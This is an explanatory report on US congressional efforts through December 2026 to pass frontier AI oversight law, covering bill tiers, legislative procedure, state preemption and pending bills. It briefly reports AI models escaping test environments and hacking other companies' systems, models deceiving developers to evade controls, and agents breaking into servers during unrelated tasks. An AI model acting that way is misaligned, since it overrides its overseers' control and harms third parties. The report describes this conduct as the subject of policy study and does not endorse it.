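# Conditions Under Which the US Congress Might Enact Frontier AI Oversight

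## What would count as a frontier AI oversight law, and what must a bill get through?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute placed binding safety duties on these companies. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Whether a safety bill becomes law depends partly on events outside Congress, such as accidents and elections, and partly on a legislative procedure that stops most bills of any kind.

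Lawmakers need a measurable way to distinguish frontier models from others, and they often use the amount of computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. To exclude small firms, the bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

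People who want oversight worry about what such a model could do if it failed or if someone misused it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Supporters also object that companies write their own safety rules. "No industry gets to police itself," said Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), citing models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Opponents think the danger is overstated and the rules too burdensome. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that companies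 can regulate themselves and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, while President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, took a middle position, saying that industry should work out the standards and Congress could then write some of them into law.

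### A ladder of possible laws

"Regulating AI" can mean anything from commissioning a report to sending people to prison. The options below are listed from mildest to most severe, with a 2026 bill as an example where one exists.

1. A study or research program. An agency measures something and informs Congress. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to monitor how AI systems research and develop later AI models.
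2. A statutory basis for CAISI. Congress writes the center's existence and tasks into law, so that a later administration cannot simply close it. Developers could still decline to hand over a model for testing.
3. Required disclosure and incident reports. A developer must publish a safety framework, meaning its plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. A summary of the July FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists the events that would count as critical. They include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), loss of control over a model, and a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls.
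4. Required outside audits. Someone with no financial tie to the developer checks its work. A narrow audit establishes whether the company follows its own framework, and a more demanding one judges whether the framework is good enough to begin with. The July FRONTIER Act contains both: yearly compliance audits for large developers, and a review of adequacy by government-licensed verifiers for the very largest.
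5. Power to block a release. Developers may release models unless officials step in. Senate negotiators wanted such a power in September 2026, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
6. Licensing. Here the default is reversed, and no model goes out until the government approves it. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
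7. A ban. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

In this report, a frontier AI oversight law is a federal statute that places binding safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Required disclosure is the minimum that qualifies. A study or a charter for CAISI does not qualify, because each gives work to a government agency and requires nothing of developers. A bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department set up a testing program for advanced AI. Such a program qualifies only if developers have to take part.

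This is a fairly low bar, since a statute that only required disclosure would meet it. The chance of *some* oversight law is therefore always at least as high as the chance of a licensing law or a ban, and a forecast of the first should not be read as a forecast of either of the others. The ladder also ranks laws by how much control the government gains, which may differ from how much they improve safety. A strict audit with real penalties could change a company's conduct more than a blocking power that no official ever uses.

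"Binding" means that a developer who ignores the duty faces a legal consequence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), on an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act, lists civil penalties and injunctions (court orders to act or to stop). This requirement excludes some arrangements that resemble a high rung of the ladder. In mid-2026, at the government's request, OpenAI launched new models only to a small group of trusted partners, and it launched GPT-5.6 broadly after the administration gave the go-ahead. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this a practice of government approval for public releases. But the framework for reviewing models before release, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Five Democratic senators complained about its unclear standards in August, in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press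 Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A president can drop the framework at will, and a company that declines to join breaks no statute.

Many binding AI laws also fall outside the definition. Export licenses for chips restrict chip sellers, and a ban on sexual deepfakes restricts whoever makes or hosts them, but neither requires a frontier developer to keep its models safe. A statute that only cancelled state AI rules would be even further from oversight, since it would reduce developers' safety duties. If it also created federal duties, it would count because of those duties.

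### Preemption: floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect that lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by putting words to that effect in a statute. Courts can also find implied preemption in a statute's structure and purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sets out. (The service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

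A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. The nonprofit ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A federal ceiling forbids states from going further.

Suppose that a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and that Congress then passes a law on the same subject.

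| What the federal law provides | What a developer in that state must do |
|---|---|
| A 15-day deadline, as a floor | Report to the state within 72 hours, as before. In states without any rule, the 15-day deadline is new |
| A 15-day deadline, as a ceiling | Report within 15 days. The 72-hour rule no longer has force |
| A 15-day deadline, with nothing about state law | Unclear until a court decides |
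| No deadline, and a prohibition on state reporting rules | Nothing |

In the unclear case, a developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But it could still argue in court that Congress wanted a single national deadline. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a later edition of the same primer, that the Supreme Court has found state laws in conflict with federal goals where Congress intended a uniform system or a regulatory ceiling. Sponsors who want a floor therefore tend to say so in the text.

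Every row of the table except the last counts as oversight. That includes the ceiling in the second row, although it leaves this particular state with a weaker rule than it had before. Preemption can also be temporary. The bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

### From introduction to a House vote

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Even a detailed outline or discussion draft has no procedural standing until a member introduces it. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

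The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject. In the House, it sometimes goes to several committees, each of which works on its own part. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair chooses among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what follows. The committee may hold a hearing, but the key step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so most unsuccessful bills fail without ever being voted on.

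Approval in committee puts a bill on a calendar, and many bills stay there. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The majority party's leaders decide which bills the House takes up, and they have two main routes. Under "suspension of the rules", the usual route for bills with wide support, the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if all 435 members vote. The other route is a special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine seats and the minority four. The rule sets the length of debate and the permitted amendments, and the bill then needs only a simple majority. A united majority can pass almost any bill through the House this way, and its leaders can also keep a popular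 bill from coming to a vote.

### The Senate's 60 votes

Senate rules don't let a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. Supporters can overcome a filibuster through a process called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of all senators agree (normally 60), further consideration is limited to 30 hours. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority, but 45 opponents can block a bill that 55 senators support by denying it cloture. Supporters may need cloture twice, since senators can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill.

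Senators seldom need to hold the floor for a filibuster to work. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* points out that the threat of one may lead the majority leader not to call up a bill, or its sponsors to accept changes they dislike to win over objectors. The 60-vote threshold therefore affects what sponsors put into a bill long before a vote. Certain budget bills avoid the threshold through a procedure called reconciliation, but senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would include most safety duties for private companies.

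The Senate can also take up or pass a bill within minutes by unanimous consent, if no senator objects. A senator who tells the leader in advance that they will object has placed a "hold" on the bill. A hold cannot defeat a bill that has 60 votes, but it forces the leader to spend days of floor time on it, which is often enough to stop a bill of middling priority.

### One text, and the president

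Both chambers have to pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise they trade amendments until they agree, or appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to write a compromise. Each chamber then votes on the compromise, and senators can filibuster it too.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case it fails. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which with full attendance means 290 representatives and 67 senators. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to satisfy the president while it is still writing the bill. This is a large obstacle for frontier AI oversight, because as late as September 2026 President Trump opposed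 any action by Congress to restrict American AI companies. With full attendance, a bill that had only the 60 Senate votes needed for cloture would be seven votes short of overriding a veto.

### Must-pass bills and the end of a Congress

Sponsors can avoid many of these hurdles by attaching their proposal to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to pass every year or by a deadline. They usually choose the annual defense authorization. Such a bill already has floor time and broad support, and a president who dislikes one section must accept it or veto the whole bill. Attaching a proposal is easier in the Senate than in the House, because Senate amendments generally don't have to relate to the bill's subject. They do after cloture, so sponsors must add an unrelated provision before then or get it into the text that leaders negotiate between the chambers. Opponents of regulation can also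 use the defense bill, which can carry a ban on state AI laws as easily as a requirement to report incidents.

Much of this bargaining happens in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats still vote, and the old majority still sets the agenda. In late 2026 that majority was Republican in both chambers, and Democrats were due to take over in January.

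A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any unfinished bill expires then, even if it has passed one chamber. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress and keep whatever support and drafting work they have built up, but the bill gets a new number and starts over in committee, possibly under a different chair.

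## Why had Congress passed no such law by the end of 2026?

From 2023 to early December 2026, members of Congress tried several times to write a frontier AI oversight law. Most attempts ended in committee or in private negotiations, without a vote. The biggest floor fight was instead over whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, and it shaped what each side would later accept in a safety bill.

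### Forums and a roadmap, 2023–2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums where senators heard from the heads of large technology companies, among others. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 mostly left it to Senate committees to write the bills. Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing in a stricter framework in September 2023, but that was not a bill either. A bill on AI innovation and accountability from Sens. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar cleared committee but expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Three years after Schumer's meetings, Congress had still added no guardrails to AI development, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

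### Two attempts to override state laws, 2025

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation as part of that year's large budget bill. The text exempted only general laws not about AI and laws meant to speed up AI's spread (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It imposed no federal duties on developers in exchange. Democrats could not filibuster the budget bill because it went through reconciliation, so the moratorium's fate depended on Republicans.

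Senate Republicans softened the moratorium by letting states keep regulating AI if they gave up federal broadband money. The amount was disputed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* mentions $500 million in new funds in the first Senate text, while Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the provision held $42 billion hostage. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release that gives Cantwell's side.

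Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, tried to save the moratorium by agreeing with one of its Republican critics, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final series of votes (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*), and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn said on the floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had protected children and performers (Newser, *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

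That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had fallen through, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The weekend before the vote, a five-year version still looked viable.

Supporters tried again in November, this time through the annual defense authorization bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, which was aimed mainly at new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), the bloc of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language. It argued that preemption would strip states of authority over civil rights, consumer protection and safety without replacing it. Unions, parents' groups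 and state lawmakers also campaigned against the measure, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Democratic opposition alone might not have kept preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill, but several Republican lawmakers and governors were fiercely opposed too (Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, 2025). On December 2, Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and said he would look for another (Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

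The defense bill became law that month with a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT had happened inside the annual defense bill. A must-pass bill could therefore include AI provisions, as long as they were less divisive than preemption.

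### The Obernolte-Trahan bill, June and July 2026

After preemption on its own had failed twice, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have placed safety duties on large developers and, in exchange, displaced state laws on the *development* of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy the models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new federal standards.

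Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, before the draft was released. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. Both reactions are in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labor and industry groups also opposed the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance so far for significant federal action.

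The sponsors introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and kept the three-year preemption. Some Democrats and safety advocates continued to oppose the bill for that reason, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. In mid-September, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support.

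By then the House was a few days from leaving for the election campaign. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Republican leaders gave no sign that they would. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, doubted that a few more weeks in session would be enough.

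### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiators were better placed. Thune had become majority leader, so he controlled the floor schedule, and Cruz controlled the committee. They and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were building on the bill that she and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Even so, progress was slow. Stan reports that Cruz scheduled a committee markup on AI before the August recess and then cancelled it, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

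The talks picked up in early September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cited people familiar with the talks who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week, but Cantwell had already raised concerns publicly. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill faced difficulties, though it was still the most likely vehicle for action that year.

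On September 14, Thune said, "Congress has a job to do." He thought guardrails for frontier models made sense, but he wanted a "light touch" and was wary of people who dwell on the worst case. He hoped to bring the bill back soon, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. The next day he was less sure that the bill would make any progress, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not see a proposal that would get a vote.

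Cruz and Klobuchar had been negotiating for weeks without introducing a bill. On September 29 both said that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated and that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck".

### Senator Kennedy's request

Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to go around the committee. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required AI companies to have a kill switch for rogue systems, which the companies rather than the government would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the bill looked like the only achievable idea in the near term. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

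On September 16, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI "kill switch" bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which ended the attempt (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to WFMD.

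One senator blocked the bill, though some headlines, including The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), attributed this to the whole Senate. Because no vote took place, the episode is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported a kill switch. Kennedy thought few would have, saying there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything.

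That week, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But senators did not expect that bill, Kennedy's bill or Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The lame-duck session up to early December

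Cruz had not ruled out a markup after the election, but by early December, about four weeks before every pending bill would expire, the lame-duck session had produced no oversight law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI safety bills were still in committee and that members were already describing their plans for the next Congress. Sanders called on both chambers to act immediately, including by pausing advanced AI.

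### Which obstacles mattered most?

Preemption of state rules was the most visible obstacle. Two Republican proposals failed over it in 2025, and it turned people who wanted regulation against the FRONTIER Act. There is some room to bargain, because many Republicans and the companies might accept federal duties to get rid of state rules, while Democrats would give up state rules only for strong federal duties. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that a strong enough standard could win her over, and Trahan has already put her name to a three-year version.

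But preemption does not explain every failure. Paul's stated objections to the kill-switch bill had nothing to do with state law. And in the Senate talks, the reported sticking point was who should test the models. Members had at least five answers:

- Tillis would have let the industry go first.
- Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.
- Trahan preferred the Commerce Department, where the public could watch, to the national security agencies.
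- Hawley and Blumenthal would give the testing program to the Energy Department.
- Cantwell called for independent testing on top of strong federal standards.

Whoever runs the tests has a large say in whether a model is judged safe enough, and under a law that allowed models to be blocked, that judgment could keep a product off the market. The dispute over testing was probably the most immediate reason the Senate negotiators had no bill to introduce. The evidence is press reporting from mid-September, about two weeks before the talks stopped, so something else may have come up in between.

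In the House, the leadership's attitude was enough to explain the outcome. Speaker Johnson did not rule out legislation. On September 14 he said, "So we may need to do something," but then stressed existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. The next day he said that the companies could police themselves. A speaker who is only half persuaded can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule.

President Trump's opposition is harder to weigh, since no oversight bill got far enough for him to sign or veto. It did not stop Thune and Cruz from negotiating, but it may have kept other Republicans from joining them. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, at the height of the public alarm. If the Senate had agreed on a bill, the president's opposition would have become a much larger problem, because few Republicans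 would have wanted to help override his veto.

The crowded calendar was the weakest of the explanations, because leaders who say there is no time for a bill mostly mean that other bills rank higher. Time was short in September. Thune returned from a five-week break on the 14th, and House members expected to leave at the end of that week. But Congress had had three years since Schumer's forums, and House leaders still found time that week to schedule a vote on legislation about the effect of data centers on electricity bills, which Republicans were eager to address before the election.

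Party discipline could not overcome these obstacles, because neither party had a settled position. Democrats generally favored heavier regulation, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Removing a single obstacle would not have been enough either. If Cruz and Klobuchar had agreed on testing in September, their bill would still have had to satisfy Cantwell's allies or find 60 votes without them, and then get past Johnson and the president.

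### The case for not legislating

Many of those who opposed these bills did not regard the lack of a law as a failure.

Johnson told reporters that "Congress is not the expert on this subject" because its members do not work in the frontier labs. He thought that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and that if the companies believed development was going too fast, they could slow down voluntarily, without the risk to the American lead over China that he saw in a moratorium. Paul said that a technology this pervasive calls for hearing from the people who work in the industry and for a real debate about how to regulate it.

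Supporters of the 2025 moratorium thought there was already too much regulation. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force by that July, by Reason's count, and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending. Supporters argued that this patchwork was holding back American companies and helping China, and that Congress should start by clearing it away.

Carson argued that state lawmakers had served as a backstop against technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Anyone who accepts that may prefer no federal law to a modest one that restricts the states. For this reason, some of the people most worried about AI also opposed the oversight bill that seemed most likely to pass.

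The China argument is strongest against a pause or a licensing system that holds models back for months. It is much weaker against required disclosure, which takes some staff time and may embarrass a company but does not delay a release. Thune said both that the country was in a race with China and that it should mitigate the more advanced threats.

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. This weakens Johnson's claim that companies can simply slow down. His point about expertise is stronger, since a test written into a statute could be out of date within a year. Several of the bills try to address this by leaving the details to an agency or outside auditors.

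Paul's complaint was fair for the kill-switch bill, which Kennedy tried to pass without hearings or debate. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors published a full draft in June and asked for comments before introducing it.

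## What would the bills now on the table do?

Every bill pending in early December 2026 was about to expire, but members of Congress were still publishing new ones, which they could reintroduce in January. Three of these were comprehensive: a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan, the SAFE AI Act (a draft by Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) and the MONITOR Act from Sen. Adam Schiff. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission before releasing one.

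### The original FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July, grew out of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act of June. That draft ran to 269 pages and also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have given CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The July bill covers only frontier models and would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of them. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026).

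The House bill sets duties in three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of those below it.

- **Frontier developers** are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.
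- **Large frontier developers** must also register, publish a safety framework and follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. About every three months, they must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.
- **Very large frontier developers** are those that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which judges whether their safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months.

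The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This reassures smaller companies that the law will not gradually spread to them. It could also become a serious gap, because training methods keep getting more efficient. If a developer built a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. It sets no maximum level of risk, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire. To counter this, the bill imposes conflict-of-interest rules and revokes a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious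 injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct.

The government's strongest power is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must rule by April 10.
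3. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires written findings.
4. A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

Before a final order, the developer can bring only constitutional claims in court. Anyone who violates an emergency order risks a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is willful. The maximum civil penalty for most other violations of the act is $1 million a day.

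The same section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried to delay a release informally on that ground.

The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal act.

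The July bill's preemption is permanent, though some descriptions give it a three-year limit. That limit was in the June draft, which would have displaced every state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the example of a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data. For the July bill, the sponsors narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk.

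The emergency power has no waiting period. Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first suitable one. If Commerce took the full 180 days and then licensed a verifier immediately, that deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

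### Trahan's revision

The revised FRONTIER Act would no longer preempt stronger state laws. It still relies on independent verifiers to evaluate developers' models, and the government could still block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three new bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The FAI, a think tank, had praised this feature of the July bill, arguing that capabilities and good practice change too quickly for Congress to write detailed technical standards into law, whereas licensed verifiers can update their methods. The weakness is that the outcome depends heavily on how good the verifiers are and how strictly Commerce licenses them.

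Dropping preemption met one of the main objections to the July bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had criticized the preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. (The July text does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, but other violations are not included.)

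Trahan lost her main Republican partner over the revision, at least for now. The July bill had three sponsors from each party. As of December 4, neither Obernolte nor any other Republican had joined the new version, although Trahan said she was still talking to him. Preemption is probably the reason. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to an AI bill that preempted state laws before he persuaded Trahan.

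### The SAFE AI Act

The bill from Jacobs (D-California), Beyer (D-Virginia) and Maloy (R-Utah) is the only one of the three new bills with support from both parties. The three representatives published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Beyer said they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments.

Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as federal inspectors are stationed at nuclear power plants. They would test models before release and also before internal use, because a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before any customer sees it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

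The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into another firm's servers while working on an unrelated task, that firm could seek damages from the developer even though nobody had told the agent to do it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill it announced would impose civil penalties on "frontier labs" for violations, but it gives neither the amounts nor a threshold for who counts as a frontier lab.

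The most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to stick to those limits. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Together these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors with no people involved. Limits on inputs would probably be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because a regulator can count chips but has no agreed unit for how capable a model is.

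Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The July FRONTIER Act would have been only partly faster, with audits due after a year but verifiers that could also have taken 18 months.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package on AI safety. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The bill has no Republican sponsor.

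MONITOR is the only one of the three bills that would require a license for each release. Independent organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing on a voluntary basis.

With too few staff, the Commerce Department would probably miss some dangerous models under the July FRONTIER Act, which allows a model's release unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. Under MONITOR, a shortage of government staff would instead leave models waiting in a queue, including harmless ones.

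### The Senate draft and three other bills

Sens. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar never published the bill they were negotiating in September. Its known details come from Reuters interviews with two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. As Stan relays their account, the draft would have created a duty of care requiring companies with the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model, its developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have.

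Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, would give testing to the Energy Department rather than Commerce.

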